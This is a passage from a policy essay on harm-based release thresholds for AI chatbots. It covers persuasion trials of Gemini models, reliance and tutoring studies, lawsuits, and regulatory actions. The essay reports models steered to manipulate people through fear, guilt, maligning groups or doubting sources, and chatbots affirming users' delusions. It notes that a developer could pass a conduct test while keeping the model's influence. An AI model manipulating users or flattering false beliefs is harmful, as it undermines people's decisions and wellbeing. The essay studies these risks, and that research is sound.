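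The odds ratios also depend heavily on the cards. In finance, explicit steering strengthened the beliefs of 49% of the relevant participants, the lowest share of the three subjects, yet finance has by far the highest odds ratio because its cards persuaded so few people. Akbulut and colleagues recognise that differences between the cards could partly explain why the model looked so much stronger in some subjects than in others. A developer could therefore lower a model's odds ratio by writing more persuasive cards, without changing the model. A threshold based on this measure would need to specify the cards as well as the cut-off.

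People can also change their minds without being manipulated. Gemini might have moved some participants by giving them accurate information, and earlier experiments that Akbulut and colleagues cite found that much of a model's persuasive effect came from the amount of factual information in its replies. A rule that blocked any model above a certain odds ratio could therefore block one for being well informed. It would help to compare the model with a version of itself that argues honestly, which is roughly what non-explicit steering provided. On health topics, this version strengthened the beliefs of 50% of participants, compared with 58% for the cards. Participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable, perhaps because of the model's built-in caution about medical subjects.

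### Why counting manipulative tactics is not enough

The trials are also a good way to check thresholds based on a model's behavior. If models that manipulate more often also change more minds, a developer could count manipulative replies before release instead of testing the model on volunteers.

Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to look for eight manipulative tactics in the conversations about public policy. At least one appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the two versions had similar effects on participants' beliefs. The odds ratio for strengthened beliefs was 1.46 under explicit steering and 1.39 under non-explicit steering. For flipped beliefs, the odds ratios were 2.10 and 1.83. Neither difference was statistically significant.

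Results were less consistent on other topics. Explicit steering strengthened more beliefs than non-explicit steering in finance, and flipped more in health. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative tactics does not consistently predict success, but they do not conclude that the tactics are ineffective.

They also looked at individual tactics. Conversations in which Gemini appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to end with the participant on its side, while those in which it maligned a group of people or cast doubt on sources of information were more likely to. These correlations are weak evidence of the tactics' effects, because the researchers did not assign the tactics at random, and a model may well use guilt when somebody is already resisting. They also did not correct for testing many combinations. The grading model agreed with human labels 95% of the time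 on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of hard ones. Random grading mistakes make a real link look weaker than it is.

The comparison between the two versions of Gemini is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned participants to them at random. It suggests that a developer could train a model to give two thirds fewer manipulative replies, and so pass a conduct test easily, without much reducing the model's influence on people's opinions. False promises and attempts to frighten people are still worth preventing. Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as harmful even when it fails, because it undermines a person's ability to decide, and a conduct threshold can rest on that argument. But such a threshold should not be presented as a measure of what happens to people, and a developer who wants to limit changed beliefs or lost money has to measure those directly.

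### The decision to release Gemini 3 Pro

This choice of measure affected a release decision in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a smaller study, with 610 participants in the UK, that the company used in that decision. Some participants talked to a Gemini model that had been told to persuade them and given manipulative tactics it could use, while others read cards. The company measured changes in their opinions and their willingness to sign a petition or donate to a cause.

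Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade and when simply asked to help a user decide. A threshold that forbade any increase in these tactics would have blocked its release. Both models beat the cards on most outcome measures, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. Google DeepMind based its judgement mainly on outcomes, because its threshold concerns what a misused model could achieve. It found that the results "did not near alert thresholds", concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was below the critical level, and released it.

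The procedure has many strengths. The company tested people before the launch, on several versions of the model, and random assignment allowed it to attribute effects to the model. After this, it is hard to argue that trials with volunteers are too slow for a release decision.

The weakness is that Google DeepMind has not published a number for the alert threshold, either in this report or in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the safety summary for a model released in February. In that summary, the company reports that the highest odds ratio for changed beliefs was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro, and adds only that this did not reach the threshold. If half of the people who read the cards changed their minds, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that 78% of those who talked to the model did, which many readers would call substantial.

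The missing number became more important a month later, when Akbulut and colleagues published their odds ratio of 4.76 for Gemini 3 Pro in finance. Outsiders can't tell whether this is above the level that would have triggered closer assessment. The studies differed in their subjects and participants, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind (2026) still reported in August that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash had not reached any of the levels in its framework. The company may have a good internal rule, but a threshold that outsiders can't check gives the public little protection against a company that changes its mind when a result is inconvenient.

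The company does seem willing to commit to launch thresholds in a related area, child safety. Its summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro mentions "required launch thresholds" that specialist teams set and the model had to meet, but it doesn't give those numbers either.

The November study was also too small to give much reassurance that Gemini 3 Pro was no more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The persuasion condition had 421 participants. Even if that many had talked to each model, and half had changed their minds after talking to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if about 60% had changed their minds after talking to Gemini 3 Pro. It would have missed an increase from 50% to 57% about half the time. Kowal and colleagues may therefore be right to suspect that Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive.

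Google DeepMind could instead require a trial to *rule out* a meaningful increase, as the FDA did for diabetes drugs. The limit might be a 30% rise in the odds, which would take a share of 50% to about 57%. If the two models are equally persuasive, a trial would need about 900 people per model for an 80% chance of ruling out that rise. Each measure of belief uses only the participants who started on one side, so the trial would have to recruit perhaps 1,800 people per model, or 3,600 in total, about a third of the number in the nine studies.

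A larger trial should also include participants from more countries. Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India responded differently from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The Indian participants were more likely to commit money in the health and policy studies, even though fewer had strengthened their beliefs. A study of British volunteers is therefore weak evidence of how a model will affect people in India, where Google also offers it.

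Google DeepMind has since given harmful manipulation more space. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 15 pages assessing it, compared with about 12 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and seven on cybersecurity.

### Can each model be slightly worse than the last?

Small increases can add up if a developer compares each model only with the previous one, and noisy trials make this more likely because they often miss such increases. In the example above, the trial would miss a 30% rise in the odds about half the time. Three such rises in a row would more than double the odds, and the developer might never see a significant change.

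On paper, Google DeepMind's threshold keeps the standard from slipping, because its baseline is a world without generative AI and its trials compare models with cards that involve no AI. In practice, the standard could still slip in two ways. First, the company's main finding on manipulation for Gemini 3 Pro combined the comparison with the cards and the absence of "significant uplift versus prior models", and a company under pressure could come to rely on whichever looked better. Second, the framework allows the company to update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, provided that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. That is sensible if the original threshold was too low, but if the company never publishes the old and new numbers, outsiders can't tell whether it corrected the threshold or relaxed its standard.

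Equal results for successive models are not conclusive either. The 3.6 reported for both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro is the largest of several odds ratios. Two models can have the same largest odds ratio and differ on all the others, and the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

A better design would keep one old model permanently available for comparison. Each new trial would randomly assign participants to the cards, the old model or the new one over the same weeks. If people in general had grown warier of chatbots, the old model's results would show it, and the developer could still measure the total change since a fixed date.

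OpenAI once used human persuaders as a different kind of reference, one that doesn't change as AI does. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes tests of whether the model's articles and conversations shifted people's political opinions more than articles by professional writers did. Overall they didn't, but the AI material was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI rated the model's persuasion in text as Medium, only just above Low, under its 2023 framework. It rated the voice version Low after a study of more than 3,800 people, in which conversations with the model shifted opinions about 65% as much as conversations with a human. When OpenAI surveyed participants again a week later, little of the effect remained.

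The Medium rating was a cautious reading of the evidence, since the model had lost or tied most of the comparisons. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, only a rating of High or Critical after safeguards would have prevented a launch, so the Medium rating had no practical effect on GPT-4o's release.

It is still a useful precedent. For more than a year, OpenAI, a leading developer, had a rule under which persuasion of real people could in principle block a model's release, and it had a way to turn trial results into a rating. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, so it is not known whether the company would have held back a valuable product over a High rating.

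The follow-up after a week also raises the question of how long the effects lasted in Google DeepMind's trials, which measured beliefs and decisions right after the conversation. If most of the change fades within days, a high odds ratio may matter little for a person's settled political views, but it could matter a great deal for a quick, irreversible decision such as a bank transfer. The timing of a trial's measurements should therefore depend on the high-stakes settings in the threshold.

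### Effects that take weeks

Emotional reliance develops over many conversations, so a single laboratory session can't reveal much about it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports the best-known longer trial, a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers followed 981 people who used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal conversations, impersonal ones or a free choice of subject. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

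The voice versions at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. People assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could choose any subject. The clearest pattern was that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, whichever version they had.

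That last finding doesn't establish that use caused the harm. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the version and the type of conversation, but participants decided for themselves how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT left the average participant better or worse off. It could support a threshold on a product feature, such as a new voice, much more easily than one on ChatGPT as a whole.

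The trial is also small. At the hypothetical rate of 15 serious cases in 10,000 people, its 981 participants would include only one or two cases on average, far too few to compare two versions. Questionnaires are more informative than counting cases because every participant's score contributes information.

Suppose scores for emotional dependence follow a bell curve, and the highest 15 in every 10,000 users count as seriously reliant. If a new version raised everyone's score by 0.057 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores vary), that number would rise to 18 in 10,000. Detecting this change by counting serious cases would take the same 287,000 people per group as before. Comparing average scores would take about 4,900 per group, which is a modest study for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

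Comparing averages relies on the assumption that the new version affects everyone similarly. If it has no effect on most people but badly harms a few who were already unwell, the average will barely change, and the trial will miss the harm that worried the developer. Testing a separate group of people at high risk would partly solve this, if the developer can recruit them and protect them during the trial.

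A four-week trial can fit between releases, but it is too short to show whether a user gradually stops seeing their friends over a year. Longer trials would have to test features that persist across versions.

### AI tutors in Sierra Leone and the United States

Trials of AI tutoring published in 2026 found opposite effects on student performance. In Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026), eight weeks of teacher-led work with a Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, studied courses taught by 30 instructors at a US university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course, which would move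 a student from the middle of the class down to about the 36th percentile.

A third trial, reported in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), tested Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it.

The trials can't show that the setting alone determines the outcome, because they also differed in the tutor, the age of the students, the subject and the way of measuring progress. A test score after eight weeks and a final grade measure different things. Still, the differences in results make sense. A teacher who leads the session can make students do the thinking, a student working alone can let the tutor do it, and a product that nobody opens has no effect.

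A model may therefore have no single educational effect on which to base a release threshold. A regulator would approve an AI tutor everywhere if it looked only at the results from Sierra Leone, but might ban it if it looked only at those from the American university. Attaching the rule to a particular use would be more sensible. A school system could require a trial in its own classrooms before it gives a tutor to every student, and stop if results fall by more than a set amount. The company that makes the underlying model could still release it, since most of the model's uses have nothing to do with schools.

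The same applies to manipulation, where Gemini's effects varied by subject and country. Akbulut and colleagues recommend testing a model in the high-risk settings where people are likely to use it. A general-purpose chatbot has many such settings, so a developer will have to choose a few in advance and leave the rest untested at launch.

### The limit on causing real harm

No ethics committee should approve a trial that tests whether a chatbot can talk people out of their savings or into refusing medical treatment, though that would be the perfect test of harmful manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues state that researchers can't defend causing real harm in an experiment, so their study used invented funds and supplements, and bonuses of a few dollars. A committee that included independent academics oversaw the work. At the end, participants had to watch a video, read an explanation and pass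 a quiz to make sure they understood what had happened.

The severe harm that the threshold concerns therefore never occurs in the trial. Someone has to infer how people would behave with their pensions from their willingness to stake a dollar. This could overestimate the risk, because people may be more careful with large sums and can look things up or ask a relative outside the laboratory, whereas Akbulut and colleagues prevented participants in the policy studies from leaving the browser window. It could also underestimate the risk, because a real manipulator could spend weeks gaining someone's trust and use what it learned about them. Adding participants wouldn't remove this uncertainty. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a Google DeepMind article about the trials, warns that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

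Capability thresholds face the same obstacle, since researchers do not let volunteers build a biological weapon to see whether a chatbot helps. In its decision on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind took into account early results from a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory work in a biological threat scenario, using either language models or only the internet. The trial used an earlier Gemini model, so the company had to judge how far the results applied to the new one. It would be inconsistent to accept this kind of inference for weapons and dismiss it for manipulation, although the steps from a laboratory task to a weapon may be easier to specify than those from a changed opinion to serious harm to someone's life.

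Researchers can use simulated users to test harmful model behavior without exposing people to it. When Akbulut and colleagues also tested Gemini with simulated users, manipulative tactics appeared in 64.5% of its replies under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, more than twice the rates with people. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. Simulations can reveal harmful behavior before people encounter it, but they can't directly measure harm to people, and a simulated user's change of mind is weak evidence that a real person would respond the same way.

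When a product is already in use, it is better to randomly assign participants to a version designed to be safer than to a riskier one. A company could take people who already talk to its chatbot for hours a day and give a random half of them a version that is less intimate or encourages breaks. If their dependence falls relative to the others, the original design was contributing to the problem. No participant gets a riskier product than the one they already had, and an independent board can end the trial early and give everyone the new version if the benefit is clear. The result comes too late for the original release, but in time to decide whether the next version should keep the original design.

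Trials will still be unable to include some people. King writes that Google DeepMind is exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes situations, such as discussions of deeply held personal beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues leave the study of how vulnerable people are exploited to future research. Someone in the middle of a psychotic episode can't readily give informed consent to a trial, and a researcher who noticed the episode would have a duty to intervene. Trials are therefore least able to observe the harm that most alarms the public, which usually comes to light through individual cases.

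## Case reports and complaints, and the decisions taken on them

A case report describes one person who came to harm while using a product. Doctors have long published such reports about medicines, but reports about chatbots more often come from families, journalists and lawyers. These reports have led companies and public authorities to act without waiting for an estimate of how common the harm is.

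### What one case can establish

A good case report can establish that a kind of harm occurs and suggest how it happens. Chatbot cases have an advantage over most drug cases because a record of the conversation often exists. If a chatbot agreed with a user's delusion for weeks and the user then acted on it, investigators can use that record to follow the events message by message.

A single case can't establish a rate, because it doesn't show how many other people used the product safely. It also rarely proves that the product caused the harm. Worldwide, about nine in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot affected nobody. Many of them would probably have told it how they felt, so families could find thousands of distressing transcripts whether ChatGPT raised the risk,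 lowered it or had no effect. If it raised the risk by 1%, about 720 more people would die each year, and nobody could tell which deaths it had caused.

Drug investigators test a suspected link by checking whether the symptom began after the patient took the drug, faded when the patient stopped, and could have another explanation. These checks work badly for emotional attachment. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* describes a 14-year-old boy in Florida who fell in love with a chatbot and spent days on end confiding in it. When his mother took away his phone as a punishment, he became despondent. After his death, she interpreted his state as a mix of withdrawal and grief. She may well be right, but a boy who was already unwell and had lost something that comforted him might have reacted the same way.

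Case reports can lead to better evidence, as they did with antidepressants. From 1990, doctors described patients who developed suicidal thoughts after starting these drugs. The patients were already depressed, so the reports couldn't show whether the drugs caused the thoughts. In 2004 the FDA drew on 24 short trials with more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on a placebo, and none died by suicide. The agency required its strongest type of warning but left the drugs on the market.

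### How drug regulators screen reports

Regulators also search for patterns across large numbers of spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and companies submit outside any formal study. One common method, the proportional reporting ratio, compares the share of a drug's reports that concern a particular problem with the share for all other drugs:

ratio = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

Here a is the number of this drug's reports that mention the problem, b is the number of its other reports, and c and d are the same counts for all other drugs. In an invented example, 20 of a drug's 500 reports concern liver failure (4%), compared with 1,000 of 100,000 for all other drugs (1%), so the ratio is 4. Under a widely used rule of thumb, a drug deserves a closer look if it has at least three reports of the problem, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic (a check on whether chance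 could explain the excess) of at least 4.

This rule sets a numerical threshold for case reports in advance. Crossing it leads to a review of the evidence, because the ratio doesn't measure risk. Publicity can inflate the ratio by prompting more people to report a problem they have read about. The ratio can also stay low when a danger is real. If patients send in thousands of reports of nausea, liver failure will make up a small share of the total even if the drug damages livers.

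Drug regulators have two further advantages. They can use sales and prescriptions to estimate how many people took a drug, which gives a sense of scale. US law also requires manufacturers to send the FDA any report of a serious and unexpected side effect within 15 days, although doctors and patients report voluntarily and many cases go unrecorded.

Evidence about chatbots is weaker on both counts. Companies know how many people use their products and for how long, but they publish only occasional figures, such as OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of distress. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but the United States has no reporting system for chatbots like the FDA's. Complaints there go to courts, state officials, newspapers and the companies themselves. Publicity affects these complaints too, since a well-known lawsuit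 will prompt more families to search a relative's phone for chatbot conversations.

A shared database would let researchers check whether self-harm makes up a larger share of complaints about companion apps than about other chatbots. But lonely people may be more likely to choose companion apps, just as depressed people are more likely to take antidepressants, so a larger share would justify a study but not, by itself, withdrawing the app.

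### The lawsuits and Character.AI

So far, lawsuits have largely served in place of a reporting system. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his suicide, and the company introduced parental controls the following month.

Character.AI, whose users create and talk to artificial characters, went further and decided to end "open-ended" chats for users under 18, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). According to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*, the company first limited these users to two hours a day, planned to lower the limit over the following weeks, and introduced age checks. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, says the full restriction took effect on 25 November 2025.

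The company attributed the change to feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, and did not cite a rate of harm that it had found too high. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) thought the timing suggested a more pragmatic motive, since the change came soon after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Both explanations could be true. Liability makes the company pay for some of the harm to users, which gives it a reason to act on a smaller probability of harm.

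However, lawsuits do this unevenly, because they follow deaths and other grave injuries that a family can connect to a product. A chatbot that left ten million people slightly lonelier might do more harm in total without giving anyone a case worth taking to court.

The restriction also had risks. According to KQED, a bioethics professor at UC Berkeley warned that teenagers might harm themselves when they lost access to their characters, and asked the state to issue a public service announcement. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) described questions about how the company would verify ages and whether the change would address the broader harms of chatbots. Nobody had good estimates of how many teenagers the chats were harming or how many the ban might harm. Character.AI was reducing everyone's access anyway, so it could have learned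 something about both by lowering the time limit for some randomly chosen groups a week or two before others.

### The attorneys general and recall procedures

On 9 December 2025 the attorneys general of 42 US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Character.AI's owner. They wanted better protection, especially for children, from chatbot replies that flatter users or encourage false beliefs, as Friedman (2025) reported in *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*. The letter's evidence was a set of individual incidents. PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025) lists several deaths, including the suicides of teenagers in Florida and California, as well as domestic violence and hospitalisations for psychosis.

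The attorneys general relied on laws that a single conversation might break, so they did not need a rate of harm. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), a law firm's summary, mentions criminal laws against encouraging someone to commit a crime, bans on giving mental health advice without a licence, and statutes that protect children online. These laws are close to a conduct threshold with limits already set, although courts would have to decide how laws designed for people and ordinary products apply to a chatbot.

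The attorneys general also requested policies on such replies, staff training, safety tests and well-documented recall procedures. The recall procedures could matter most for a release threshold, because a recall affects a product that people already use. But a company can have a good recall procedure and still not know when to use it. If it recalled a model after any delusional reply, it would probably have to recall every model it makes, given rates like the one Sharma and colleagues found for Claude. Somebody therefore has to choose a number that triggers a recall, or describe a type of reply so serious that one confirmed example is enough.

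Storyboard18 (2025) reported another demand, that companies promptly notify users whom they have exposed to potentially harmful replies, as they would after a data breach. This could improve the evidence more than the recall procedures, because a company would first have to identify the affected users and could then count them and follow up on what happened to them. Notification might also alarm many people who were never in danger, since automated graders raise so many false flags for rare problems.

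The letter was a request backed by the possibility of legal action. It arrived while the Trump administration was preparing an order to limit the states' power to regulate AI.

### TikTok Lite's reward scheme

European regulators had a firmer rule to apply in 2024, when TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a separate version of its app, in France and Spain. Users could earn points for watching videos, liking content, following creators and inviting friends, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*. Agence Europe's *TikTok definitively withdraws its ‘TikTok Lite Rewards’ programme from EU* (2024) reports that the main worries were addiction and mental health, particularly among minors.

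Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess risks before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on those risks, so the Commission did not have to prove that TikTok Lite's rewards scheme was addictive. *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU* (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024) records that TikTok launched the scheme without this assessment and then missed the Commission's extended deadlines for it. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, then threatened to suspend the scheme unless TikTok supplied "compelling proof of its safety", the Observatory reported.

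TikTok suspended the scheme soon after the European Commission opened its case on 22 April. TikTok then committed to withdrawing it from the EU permanently, and the Commission made that commitment binding on 5 August. The process took 105 days, much less than the two-year trials the FDA wanted for diabetes drugs.

Because the assessment was missing, the Commission had a simple fact to establish, and TikTok, which had the data, had to provide the evidence. But the settlement meant that nobody had to find out whether the scheme was addictive. TikTok gave up a minor feature in a new app, and a company with its main product at stake would surely have fought harder. If TikTok had filed a weak assessment on time, the Commission would have had to argue about its contents, and evidence of harm would have mattered much more.

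### The school restrictions of September 2026

On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted generative AI within hours of each other. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026) describes a one-year moratorium on its use by nearly 600,000 students from preschool to eighth grade. The city made exceptions for students with disabilities and those learning English, among others. Up to 50,000 high school students can use five approved tools under supervision, but companion chatbots are banned for students of all ages.

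Los Angeles blocked generative AI on district devices for an estimated 378,000 students of all ages. Dale (2026) reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the announcement surprised members of the school board, and that students could still use AI for schoolwork on their own devices unless they signed in to a district account.

Both policies grew out of parents' concerns about technology in schools, according to *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026). Officials in both cities emphasised how little anyone knew. In the city's transcript, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), New York's mayor said "I have yet to see a study" showing benefits for elementary and middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. State senator Jabari Brisport recalled that the state had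 more than a decade of evidence when it banned phones in schools, and he was happy not to wait that long again. The Los Angeles school district's chief academic officer called AI "an emerging technology".

Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), published two months later, largely supports the claim that the evidence is thin. Walker, Fesler and colleagues had collected 1,686 papers on AI in education by the end of June, and only 52 met their standard for strong causal evidence.

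That comparison makes the field look worse than it is, because the collection also includes descriptive studies and reviews that never tried to measure cause and effect. Of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments (studies that estimate effects without random assignment). A language model screened the papers, and people reviewed the 97 it passed on. Thirty-two met the standard, about one in six of the 201. The total also varies between reviewers. In *The education of an AI skeptic*, Deming (2026) read more than 75 studies, mostly randomised trials, and found some cause for optimism.

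For New York's decision, who took part in the studies matters more than how many studies there are. Only five of the 42 papers on students' use of AI covered US schools, and most of the new ones concerned colleges and universities. None established whether gains in learning last. This evidence can't show whether a New York seven-year-old would be better or worse off with an AI reading tutor.

Walker and colleagues found that AI seemed more helpful when students used it to understand new material than when it did the work for them, although neither use improved learning consistently. Restricting tools that produce finished work would fit this evidence better than restricting by age. The city applied a similar idea to its high school pilots, choosing tools partly because they were meant to keep the student as the main thinker.

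Requiring proof of benefit wouldn't necessarily have produced a better decision, because a company that needed favourable evidence could easily have found some. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) described an audit of 39 studies that had pooled earlier research on AI in education. All 39 reported benefits, and the audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed.

School districts also have more freedom than regulators, because they are choosing what to use in their own classrooms. Similarly, a hospital can decline to stock an approved drug without showing that it is dangerous. New York's decision is therefore a poor precedent for withholding a model from everyone. It is easier to defend as a precaution. If the benefits for young children are uncertain, a one-year pause with exceptions gives up little, so even a modest chance of harm could justify it.

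But the year may not produce much evidence about those children. The city has promised a report on the moratorium and the pilots. Since hardly any younger classes will use generative AI, the city will have to compare them with classes from earlier years or other districts. If the city had used a lottery to let some schools continue with a supervised tool, it would have had a fair comparison.

### User counts in China's rules

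China's rules for human-like AI services, which include companion chatbots, require safety assessments when services reach a certain number of users. The rules came into force on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that providers must submit an assessment to the provincial internet regulator before launching a service, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* shows that the draft rules also required an assessment when new technology significantly changed a service.

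These numbers determine when a provider must examine its service, much as an alert threshold does for a dangerous capability. They don't set a limit on emotional dependence. China's monthly figure is 450 times lower than the 45 million users that bring a platform under the EU's strictest rules, so it will apply to services much earlier in their growth.

A service assessed at 100,000 monthly users would have about 150 seriously reliant users, at the invented rate of 15 in 10,000. A randomised comparison across all its users could detect a doubling of that rate, but the service would have far too few users to detect a 20% increase.

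### Acting without a measured level of harm

The decisions have a good deal in common:

| Decision | Evidence behind it | Basis for acting |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | Lawsuits, and feedback from regulators, experts and parents | The company's own choice |
| Attorneys general write to 13 companies | Deaths, hospitalisations and other incidents | Existing state laws, including those protecting children |
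| European Commission acts on TikTok Lite | Suspected addictiveness, especially for minors | A missing risk assessment, required of very large platforms |
| New York and Los Angeles restrict AI in schools | Parents' concerns and a lack of good studies | Control over their own schools |
| China requires safety assessments | General concern about human-like services | A launch or a number of users |

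None of these decisions depended on a measured level of harm. Concern for a vulnerable group was a more common factor than procedure or the number of users. Children or teenagers were a major concern in the four US and European decisions, while a missing assessment was decisive only for TikTok Lite, and the number of users mattered only for TikTok Lite and in China. The attorneys general relied mainly on what chatbots had said.

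These are also cases in which somebody acted. Authorities may have examined other products, found little harm and left them alone without attracting attention. The pattern therefore shows that decision-makers can act without measuring harm, but it doesn't show that they would ignore a good measurement if they had one.

There is a reasonable case for using such triggers in place of harm thresholds. The total harm from a product depends on how often it hurts someone, how badly, and how many people use it. The number of users is usually the easiest of these to count. Suppose a regulator knows only that between 1 and 20 in every 10,000 users become seriously reliant. A service with 45 million users would have between 4,500 and 90,000 seriously reliant users, so even the lowest estimate would justify a careful look. A service with 1,000 users would have two at most. A company can also tell in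 advance whether it has passed a user count or filed an assessment, and both facts are hard to dispute.

The opposing view is that these triggers let authorities act without evidence, and sometimes let companies avoid producing any. A user count is a poor guide when services differ widely in risk. A companion app with 90,000 very lonely users, 2% of them seriously reliant on it, would have 1,800 such users. A general chatbot with a million users, 0.15% of them seriously reliant, would have 1,500, yet only the chatbot would exceed China's monthly user threshold. China reduces this problem by also requiring an assessment at launch, but a company can write a long assessment that reveals little.

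It is also hard to use evidence to lift a restriction that was imposed without it. New York blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, and by May its schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" it (Mills Rodrigo, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, 2026). The Stanford reviewers found only 20 strong causal papers published by September 2025, so neither decision can have been based on much research. The new moratoriums in New York and Los Angeles cover a single school year, and some school board candidates in Chicago want three years (Axios, *AI backlash comes to the classroom*, 2026). These are fixed periods, and even New York's AIM Coalition, which campaigned for a complete moratorium, is concerned that the city lacks metrics for evaluating the tools.

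Procedure and reach seem good reasons to demand evidence or to pause a product briefly, because a mistake would do little harm and the authority can use the pause to gather data. They are weak reasons for a permanent ban. When the authority imposes a restriction, it should therefore state what result would end it. For example, New York could agree to readmit a tool if a randomised trial in its own schools ruled out a fall in test scores of more than 0.05 standard deviations.

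Case reports could trigger the same kind of response. If independent clinicians confirmed three serious cases within a year in which a chatbot had encouraged the same dangerous belief or behaviour, the developer would have to disclose how many people had used that version, search its records for similar conversations, and keep extra protections in place until it had completed a larger study. Three cases would be enough to require this investigation, even though they wouldn't prove that the chatbot had raised the overall rate of harm.

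## Population statistics, and the objection that claims of societal harm cannot be refuted

Case reports can't show whether AI is reducing employment in a country or distorting its elections. These effects appear, if at all, in population statistics such as payrolls and vote shares. The statistics can support a release threshold only if some observation in them could block a particular model's release. Employment and elections are good places to look for such an observation, because both have plenty of data and some bold forecasts.

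### Call-centre employment since ChatGPT

Answering customers' questions looks like one of the easiest jobs for a chatbot to take over. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs, reports that global headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after no such fall in any earlier quarter since 2009. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment and other office work moved together until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Since then, call-centre employment has stalled or fallen while other office work has continued to grow, so a general slump in office jobs doesn't explain the decline.

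Figures from the Philippines, a centre of the industry, seem to contradict this. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports an industry association's count of 1.68 million workers in contact centres and related business services, up 4%, or about 60,000. Both sets of figures could be right, since one country can gain jobs while the world loses them, and the Philippine total covers more than call centres.

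Neither figure shows what would have happened without AI. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan points out that Philippine firms might have hired even more people without automation. American proposals to discourage offshoring could also hold back hiring, whatever effect chatbots have.

It is hard to find a release that these numbers could have stopped. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, call-centre employment was still growing. The first year-on-year fall apparently came in the third quarter of 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT's launch. Revelio Labs published its analysis in October 2026, so a regulator could have cited the decline against GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out the following month. But Astra had not yet displaced any workers, and blocking it would have left every earlier model and every rival in use.

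### Young workers in exposed occupations

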